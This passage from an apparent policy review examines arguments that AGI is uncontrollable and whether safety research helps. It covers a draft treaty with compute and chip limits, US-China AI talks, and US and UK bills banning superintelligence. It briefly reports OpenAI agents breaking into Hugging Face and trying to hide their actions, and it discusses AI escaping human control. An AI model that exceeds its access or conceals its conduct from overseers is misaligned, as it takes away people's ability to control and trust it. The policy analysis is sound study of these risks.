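The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out another difficulty, that the principle doesn't specify how many decisions to consider at once. Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new AI model adds 0.1%. The regulator would approve each model individually but refuse twenty considered together, because their total risk would be about 2%. Vredenburgh adds that the threshold is probably vague, so no single model would clearly be the one that crossed it. Given how politicians have dealt with climate change, she doubts that they will think long term.

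A proof would help here, since a theorem about every possible AGI is a reason to decide about the technology as a whole. But companies will approach AGI in small steps, and the rule "never get near it" is useless until someone defines "near". Ellen's precaution therefore also depends on solving the demarcation problem.

Ellen also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, put a few million dollars into investigating whether the control problem is unsolvable before spending hundreds of millions more on work that assumes it has a solution. It had already spent tens of millions on such work. He compares the search for safe AGI to the search for perpetual motion, which went on for centuries because nobody had shown that it was hopeless. In the proposed investigation, researchers would first define "control", "AGI" and "staying safe" precisely enough to reason about.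 They would then state the rules that any such physical system must obey, and try to derive a contradiction between controlling AGI and keeping people safe.

This seems cheap for what it might reveal. The main danger is that people hired to find a disproof will accept one too easily. It would be better to pay for a proof or a disproof, and to pay other people to look for errors in it. Yampolskiy would presumably agree, since he wrote in *I’m an AI expert*, published in The Hill, that a proof either way would be the most important ever.

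### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the control problem is solvable. Ideally, he wants a constructive proof, which would show how to build a controlled AGI and not merely that one could exist. He thinks the lack of any such proof is a sign of how dangerous creating superhuman intelligence would be.

This argument conflates the claim that somebody could, in principle, control AGI with the claim that a particular AGI is safe enough to switch on.

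Both sides bear the burden of proof for the first claim. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that calling friendly AI impossible is a statement about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy makes this kind of statement when he writes that no safe design for superintelligence exists. He has to prove it, just as the optimists have to prove the opposite, and until one side does, neither position should be assumed true.

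His case for the second claim is much stronger. A developer who switches on an AGI exposes billions of people to a risk they haven't agreed to, so it's reasonable to ask the developer for evidence, though it's hard to decide how much to require.

No other technology would be allowed if its developer had to prove that it would never cause harm. Yampolskiy himself quotes engineers who say that nobody can fully test even a simple piece of code, and doctors prescribe medicines after trials that can miss a rare side effect. Yampolskiy replies in The Hill that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is better than a one-in-ten chance, and he seems to accept this in his 2022 paper, which ends by calling for more money for safety research because making AI somewhat safer is "a lot better than doing nothing".

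A proof that some controllable design exists would be too weak, because a regulator could learn nothing from it about the AGI that a company wants to release. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's standard, an estimate of the risk with a provable margin of error, lies between the two and is the most useful of the three.

Ordinary technologies can get close to that standard by accumulating a record. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that $p$ is below some limit therefore needs roughly

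$$n \approx \frac{3}{\text{limit}}$$

trials without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, that is three million trials. Airlines fly millions of times a year, and when a plane does crash, investigators find out why and engineers fix the fault.

AGI developers can't build up a safety record like that of airliners for the failures that matter most, because the first such failure might leave nobody to investigate it. Tests in a closed environment are evidence of safety only if the system behaves the same way outside it, and a system clever enough to recognise a test might behave differently once released. The burden-of-proof argument therefore works without requiring perfection, since airliners meet a standard that AGI does not.

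The argument that nobody has good enough evidence of safety today also works without an impossibility theorem, but it only gives a reason to wait. To justify never building AGI, somebody would have to prove that no future method could supply that evidence.

Yampolskiy doesn't ask for a permanent ban himself. He wants people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and to trade some capability for control, because he thinks more capable and general systems are harder to predict and control. Developers could stop short of AGI and build a collection of narrow systems, each superhuman in its own field. He admits that such a collection might act as an AGI when combined, in which case his own arguments would apply to it. He also expects less restricted designs to outcompete restricted ones, so developers would be unlikely to give up capability unless the law required it.

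### Whether safety research can do harm

In calling for more safety research, Yampolskiy assumes that it does at least some good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that it may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet off the ground, asks for chalk to improve her grip. A fall from that height might only break a few bones, but the chalk would help her climb higher and so fall further, which is why a bystander who cares about her should not give it to her.

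Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** AI will suffer a safety failure at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison.** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
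4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't provide safety measures. That conclusion doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time. Aviation checklists may have led to bigger planes and so to deadlier crashes, but the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

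To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a first failure in year 1 would kill 10,000 people, and each year of delay would multiply the toll by ten. Without safety research, the first failure is equally likely in years 1, 2 and 3, and the expected toll is 370,000. With safety research, it is equally likely in years 3, 4 and 5, and the expected toll is 37 million.

Cappelen and colleagues examine three replies. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. In the example, safety research would need a 99% chance of preventing failure altogether just to offset the rising toll. That figure depends heavily on how steeply the toll rises. If the toll only doubled each year, 75% would be enough.

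Cappelen and colleagues don't expect such success. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches, and that there is a realistic cap on how reliable these can become. Safety also requires precision, whereas almost any use of great power can do damage. Developers could use AI to improve safety, but if its powers to protect and to harm grew together, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad moment would be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make failure certain, because nobody has shown where the cap lies or that the yearly risk can't keep falling. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) disputes a related assumption, made in later work by two of the three, that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

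The second reply is mitigation, which means accepting that the climber will fall and putting cushions on the ground. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that mitigation may delay the first failure until AI is more dangerous. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea even though the climber would go higher, because handles would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she fell. Some AI safety measures may be like these handles, and the argument doesn't count against them.

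They call the third reply holism. Its supporters accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but argue that all the other consequences count too. People might learn more from a serious failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, and that any estimate of the benefits is a gamble.

Holists have a better point about later failures. An early AI failure might not end AI development the way the climber's first fall ends her climb, and if it doesn't, people gain nothing by letting it happen. If AI fails in every one of the five years in the numerical example, whatever happened before, about 111 million people die in total. Safety research that prevents the failures in years 1 and 2 then saves 110,000 lives, even though the first failure now kills a million people instead of 10,000.

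Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that one should save the village, even though the first attack to succeed will then be bigger. They reply that the case of AI is less clear, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and because AI that seems safe attracts investment, which brings the worst disaster closer. They grant that this case is complicated.

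The argument depends on whether a small disaster would stop AI development. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) classify the ways humanity might survive AI, including a ban. According to Vredenburgh, they think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. She sees three problems with relying on an accident. A regulator who relaxed the rules in the hope of one would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to help others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to cause a ban without being bad enough to end humanity. And some dangers may give no early warning. For example, before the financial crisis, banks ran down their reserves for years while the system kept absorbing shocks, until it reached a tipping point.

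The third premise is also doubtful, because "safety" covers very different activities. Readers who discussed Cappelen and colleagues' abstract online pointed out that some researchers' main safety proposal is to stop development. A halt keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the argument supports it. Another reader agreed that the criticism applies to alignment methods, but noted that companies are rushing ahead even without any promising ones. If they would build equally powerful AI anyway, withholding such methods achieves little. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up, and they leave open whether it should lead to bans, limits on hardware or a move away from certain kinds of safety research.

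The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt is less cautious in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion essay in Scientific American. He accepts Yampolskiy's argument that AI is uncontrollable, and reasons that every safety measure will have gaps and that a superintelligence will find them all. In his view, safety research mostly reassures people that a solution will arrive in time, and so enables reckless development. He wants a global pause on frontier AI while people debate what to do.

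He put this to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, who answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". That's true, but Leike said that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to continue. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of aligned AI from 1% to 2%, and that this may be better than nothing. Hunt thought the increase was more like from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

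Yampolskiy's figures actually support Hunt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds AGI and a 1% chance that it would be aligned. The chance of ending up with a misaligned AGI is then

$$0.50 \times 0.99 = 0.495$$

or 49.5%. If research raises the chance of alignment to 2% but also encourages people to build AGI, it does more harm than good once the chance of building exceeds about 50.5%. A tiny amount of false reassurance would therefore cancel the benefit. If the research instead raised the chance of alignment from 1% to 50%, the chance of building AGI could rise from 50% to 99% before the research did any net harm.

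The case against safety research is therefore strongest for people who are convinced that it will almost certainly fail. Even they have no reason to object to research on preventing AGI, as long as it makes AGI less likely. Demarcation research might not always do so, because a published list of the work most likely to lead to AGI would also help anyone trying to build it.

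## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence until it is safe

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a ban on AGI would be useless unless all the powerful states agreed to it, but they didn't say what those states would sign. The most detailed draft treaty, with a commentary on its articles, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and they presented a shorter version at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They think superintelligence could one day be safe, so they propose a pause that lasts until researchers know how to align it, which might take decades.

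The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows which training run would first produce such a system, so members would also promise not to allow work that brings it materially closer. If a developer broke the training limits without permission, the other members would assume it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said. Scher and colleagues want the halt to start before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because such an AGI might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

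The United States and China would run the coalition through an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. A technical body under the council would keep the registers, send inspectors and propose new limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting was a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Each council member would have a veto. That would stop either country from loosening the rules alone, but it would also let either block the tighter limits that will probably be needed as AI methods improve.

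### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute, in bands:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, unless the technical body makes an exception |
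| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal, with the same exceptions |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to check that the run used only methods on an approved list, then approve it in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

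The treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model and about 4 × 10^24 for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The largest training runs that year probably passed 10^26, a hundred times the limit. Developers publish few figures for their newest models, but a company that trained another frontier model would almost certainly break the treaty.

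People could keep using existing models. Many are free to download, so no government could recall them, and the 10^23 limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues set the main limit below the existing frontier because better methods will make a 10^24 model more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what the naval powers already had, and required them to scrap dozens of large warships.

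### Counting chips

Governments could enforce these limits because a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared site within 120 days. Each government would give the technical body a register of these clusters, update it at least every 90 days, and report any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

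The figure of 16 comes from how long an illegal run would take. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 630{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about a week, to reach the monitored band. They would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about four if they ran at half their top speed, which is more realistic. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to break the ban by accident, and a cheat with one small cluster would wait years for a model well behind the frontier.

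The rule is weaker for models that already exist. The same 16 chips could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in ten weeks at full speed, or five months at half speed. Someone could therefore download a powerful model and illegally modify it on unmonitored hardware.

Governments would first have to find the existing chips. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. To find smaller ones, they would combine sales records, electricity use, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

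Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips were running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. At first they would need continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant monitoring devices built into the chips could later replace some of these inspections, but these are still in early development.

### Restricting research

A limit on compute will not hold for long if researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of today's 10^26 runs in a little over four years. A single discovery can also suddenly cut the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut it about sevenfold. If someone found a way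 to build superintelligence with few chips, counting chips would be almost useless for preventing it.

The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This brings back the demarcation problem, which Scher and colleagues partly address by making every training method in the monitored band illegal unless the technical body has put it on the approved list. Nobody then has to recognise a dangerous method in advance. But a researcher working at a whiteboard or on a small cluster would still need to know which questions were off limits, and the technical body would have to decide that case by case.

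Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as a necessity. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work.

Controlling research on algorithms is probably the weakest part of the plan. A new algorithm is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a lot of electricity, because it can be sent in an email. Inspectors might not learn of it until somebody used it in a monitored run, which a careful cheat would avoid. The small number of experts makes research easier to control, but this helps less if AI systems can do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that once such systems exist, governments would have to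 control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive.

### Countries that refuse to join

Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries outside the treaty. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project directly, possibly by sabotage.

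This is stricter than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the model for much of the draft, because Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. The NPT also offers a way to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but has a status that China disputes. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

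Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign the full treaty. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows, which is how arms control has usually developed. But they warn that delay makes a halt harder, because chips spread, methods improve and states may build secret data centres. If the early stages take too long, the final stage may no longer work.

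### Why a 10% risk would be enough

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft treaty would have major drawbacks. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments would also gain powers they could abuse.

They think the risk of extinction outweighs all of this, even for someone who considers extinction unlikely. They say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Regulators in other fields, such as nuclear power, impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer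 people. On this view, a halt is justified without an impossibility proof, and would be even if the chance of extinction were 1%, which is still far higher than any regulator accepts.

This shows that a 10% risk is too high, but not that a halt would lower it. That depends on what happens during the halt and how it ends. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk, and that decades of research would cut this to 1%. Suppose also that the treaty has a one-in-five chance of collapsing first, and that the scramble afterwards would carry a 15% risk. With the treaty, the total risk is

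$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.038$$

or 3.8%. The treaty would cut the risk by more than half, even though its collapse would leave people worse off than if they had never signed it. But the calculation relies on the 1%, and so on alignment being solvable.

### Objections to a halt

Critics of pauses often warn of a hardware overhang. Companies would keep making better chips during a halt, and once it ended, developers could use them all at once. AI would then improve in one jump instead of by small steps, leaving people less time to notice and fix each new danger. The draft is open to this objection because it allows chip-making to continue and owners to keep their existing chips.

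A planned end to the halt need not produce a jump, though, because the technical body sets the limit on training and could raise it slowly. If it tripled the limit every year, developers would need more than four years to get from 10^24 back to 10^26 FLOP, however many chips had accumulated. The halt would also reduce demand for chips, since nobody could use them for large training runs.

A sudden end to the treaty is more worrying. About 26,000 H100s running at half speed could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. If a government expelled the inspectors and took over its own data centres, other countries would have roughly three months to respond. Scher and colleagues concede that dismantling the chips and the factories would extend this to a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI, and they trust that good verification and a firm response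 would be enough.

Another common objection is that a halt slows only those who are careful. Scher and colleagues agree, and this is a fair criticism of companies that pause on their own. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted, without enforcement elsewhere, the delay would probably be a couple of years. They therefore want a global treaty. A careful country could still lose out to a member that cheated in secret, so the strength of the objection depends on whether inspectors would catch the cheating.

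Some critics doubt that they would. If a government hid 400 clusters of 16 H100s and linked them together, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a year at half their peak speed. They would cost around $200 million at 2025 prices, which is not much for a large state. But ordinary internet connections would slow the training considerably, and the draft limits each cluster's memory to make such a scheme harder. The government would also have to get 6,400 chips past the people counting them and keep everyone at 400 sites quiet for a year. A secret run seems difficult but not impossible, and it would get easier as methods improved. The critics are largely right about research, as opposed to chips.

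Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to halt until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They say a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, or governments would have to control the use of models too. Their own draft now faces that problem. They wrote it in 2025 on the assumption that existing AI was safe to keep running, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. A government that adopted the draft today would have to decide which existing models people could still run, and a limit on training doesn't help with that.

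A short pause might be enough if AI could take over alignment research, a goal that teams at OpenAI and Anthropic have pursued. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs would be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust with it. They think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer in case five years isn't enough.

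A treaty that tracks chips and researchers might also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow and their use transparent.

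### If the halt could never end

The draft would keep its restrictions until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting them:

- alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
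- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the development.

None of these conditions requires a proof of safety, so the halt could still end even if it were impossible to *guarantee* that AGI is safe.

If some of the risk is irreducible, the conditions for lifting the ban become dangerous, because they depend on research progress and expert confidence but set no maximum risk. Researchers could solve one problem after another for 20 years and bring the risk from 40% down to a floor of 10%. Experts might then sincerely agree that the methods worked, and the coalition would lift the ban at a level of risk that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable today. A numerical limit, such as a risk below one in a million, would prevent this, although nobody yet knows how to measure the risk that precisely.

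A proof of irreducible risk also changes the earlier calculation. Suppose research can't get the risk below 10%. If the coalition lifts the ban on schedule, the total is

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.11$$

or 11%, slightly worse than building superintelligence now. If the coalition never lifts it, only the chance of collapse remains, and the total is 3%. The treaty would then be worth signing mainly if it *didn't* end, apart from the value of the years it bought. The 3% is optimistic, because a ban without an end has more time to collapse. Once the chance of collapse passes two in three, the permanent ban is riskier than building now.

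If the proof showed that catastrophe was certain in the long run, no honest consensus could satisfy the treaty's conditions for ending the pause. The pause would become non-development without any change to the treaty's text. Governments openly made a similar change in 1995, when the members of the NPT, in force since 1970, extended it indefinitely.

A permanent ban has no planned restart, so the overhang objection applies only if the ban breaks. But if it broke after 30 years, the stock of chips might be enormous, which is a good argument for dismantling the chip factories, the option that Scher and colleagues rejected. Dismantling them seems wasteful if people expect to need them again, but if they never will, the decade's warning it would give of any attempt to cheat may be worth more than the AI services that the chips provide.

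A proof that everyone believed might make cheating less common. During a pause, each country expects the race to resume and has a reason to prepare by stockpiling chips or training experts. It may also hope that a secret project would give it unrivalled power. Neither motive makes sense for a government convinced that superintelligence would destroy it too. But a government that doubted the proof would still be tempted, and so might one willing to accept a 10% risk.

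The definition would also need revising, because an AGI might gradually make the planet uninhabitable, as Landry and Ellen fear, without ever being able to "plan and successfully execute" that outcome. The training limits would probably still cover such a system, because they apply to any large training run, whatever the model is for.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which would have to lead the coalition, have begun to talk about AI. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to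 continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The channel is meant for emergencies such as an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other, where the victim might mistake an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether the text even defines an "incident", and who would answer at each end.

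Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

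All this would fit into the first, confidence-building stage of Scher and colleagues' plan. The two governments have not announced any limits on training, counts of chips or inspections, and they are moving further apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The draft treaty, by contrast, would allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

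Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The draft treaty would stop developers from training those models.

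## Bills and public statements calling for a ban

Campaigners and a few legislators have proposed halts like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has. The proposals differ most in how long the restrictions would last, and therefore in how a proof that superintelligence can never be safe would affect them.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Most scientists must agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support building it. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The organisers' worries range from economic displacement to human extinction, but the institute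 also thinks that AI tools could help people flourish.

A proof of certain catastrophe would make this prohibition permanent, as it would the pause in Scher and colleagues' treaty. A weaker proof might also be enough, because of the word "controllably". If somebody proved only that people can't control a superintelligence, which is roughly Yampolskiy's claim, the prohibition would stay even though the superintelligence might treat people well, because nobody could develop it controllably.

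If the proof showed only that some of the risk can't be eliminated, the outcome would depend on what scientists mean by "safely". They might agree that the risk can't be reduced below 1%, but whether 1% is safe enough isn't a scientific question. The second condition gives the public a veto over a risk that the experts are willing to take. As with the treaty, the prohibition could still end despite a proof that nobody can guarantee safety.

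Even a disputed proof could keep the prohibition in force. If a third of the experts believed it, there would be no broad consensus that superintelligence was safe, even if most experts thought the proof was wrong. The wording therefore puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence, as Yampolskiy wants. The phrase "not lifted before" would also let a government keep the ban after scientists and the public had agreed to end it.

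Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo, with almost a third of respondents in neither camp. This is weak evidence of support for a permanent ban, since someone may agree with a prohibition because it can be lifted. Public buy-in might also depend on more than safety, as voters who dislike data centres might refuse their consent to a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

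### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released the bill on 23 September. According to the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI.

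The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). That is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, but less than a tenth of what the largest training runs probably used in 2025. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

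The condition for ending the pause is administrative and doesn't require anyone to show that advanced AI has become safe, so a proof that it never will be wouldn't extend the pause. The department could respond to the proof by refusing every application, but the condition doesn't oblige it to. A president who wanted the pause to end could hire the staff quickly and approve lax rules. This is a realistic worry, given that Donald Trump told the United Nations that week, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

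In March 2026 Sanders had already introduced a U.S. Senate bill with a different kind of condition. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". If AGI can never be safe, the only law that fits this description might be a permanent ban on AGI, and passing it would let construction resume.

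The other half of the new bill, the ban on superintelligence, has no condition for lifting it. Its scope depends on the definition, which the sponsors narrowed within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have prohibited AGI, and it might have prohibited existing models, which arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks. The later version requires a system to *exceed* people across most domains. Both versions add a second test, which a system meets if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the later one also mentions humanity's destruction.

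The narrower definition does not cover an AGI that equals people at everything without surpassing them. Such an AGI may never exist, because a machine that matched people at every task would probably do most tasks better, if only by working faster. Casar pointed to the bill's additional ban on AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On a strict reading of "deceive", the bill would therefore ban some existing models, and the list of precursors would matter more than the definition of superintelligence.

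People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. These measures would be of little use once somebody had built a system capable of overthrowing the government, so the bill depends on catching developers early, through the charters and the list of precursors.

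Several employees of AI companies support the bill, though not always because they want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Both statements are compatible with thinking only that superintelligence is not safe yet.

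### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the draft. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement.

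The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. Sobel had used a different definition in an earlier amendment about an AI "kill switch". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that definition covered systems that could autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

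These definitions would treat some imaginary systems quite differently. The table leaves aside the rules on precursors and the American pause.

| Imaginary system | US summary, 3 September | US bill, 23 September | UK draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AGI that equals people at every task, surpasses them at none and couldn't overpower a state | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| A superintelligence that could defeat an army but always obeys people | Banned | Banned | Banned |
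| A program that could paralyse Britain's police and army by hacking, and can do nothing else | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Self-sustaining machinery, less intelligent than people, that slowly makes the planet uninhabitable | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

Landry and Ellen fear the machinery in the last row, which none of the three definitions would cover. The drafters were evidently thinking of an AI that seizes power.

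The UK draft would make even an obedient superintelligence illegal because of what it *could* do, so solving alignment would not make it legal. The draft sets no end date for the prohibition and no condition for lifting it. By contrast, a minister's emergency order against a particular developer would last at most six months unless the minister renewed it.

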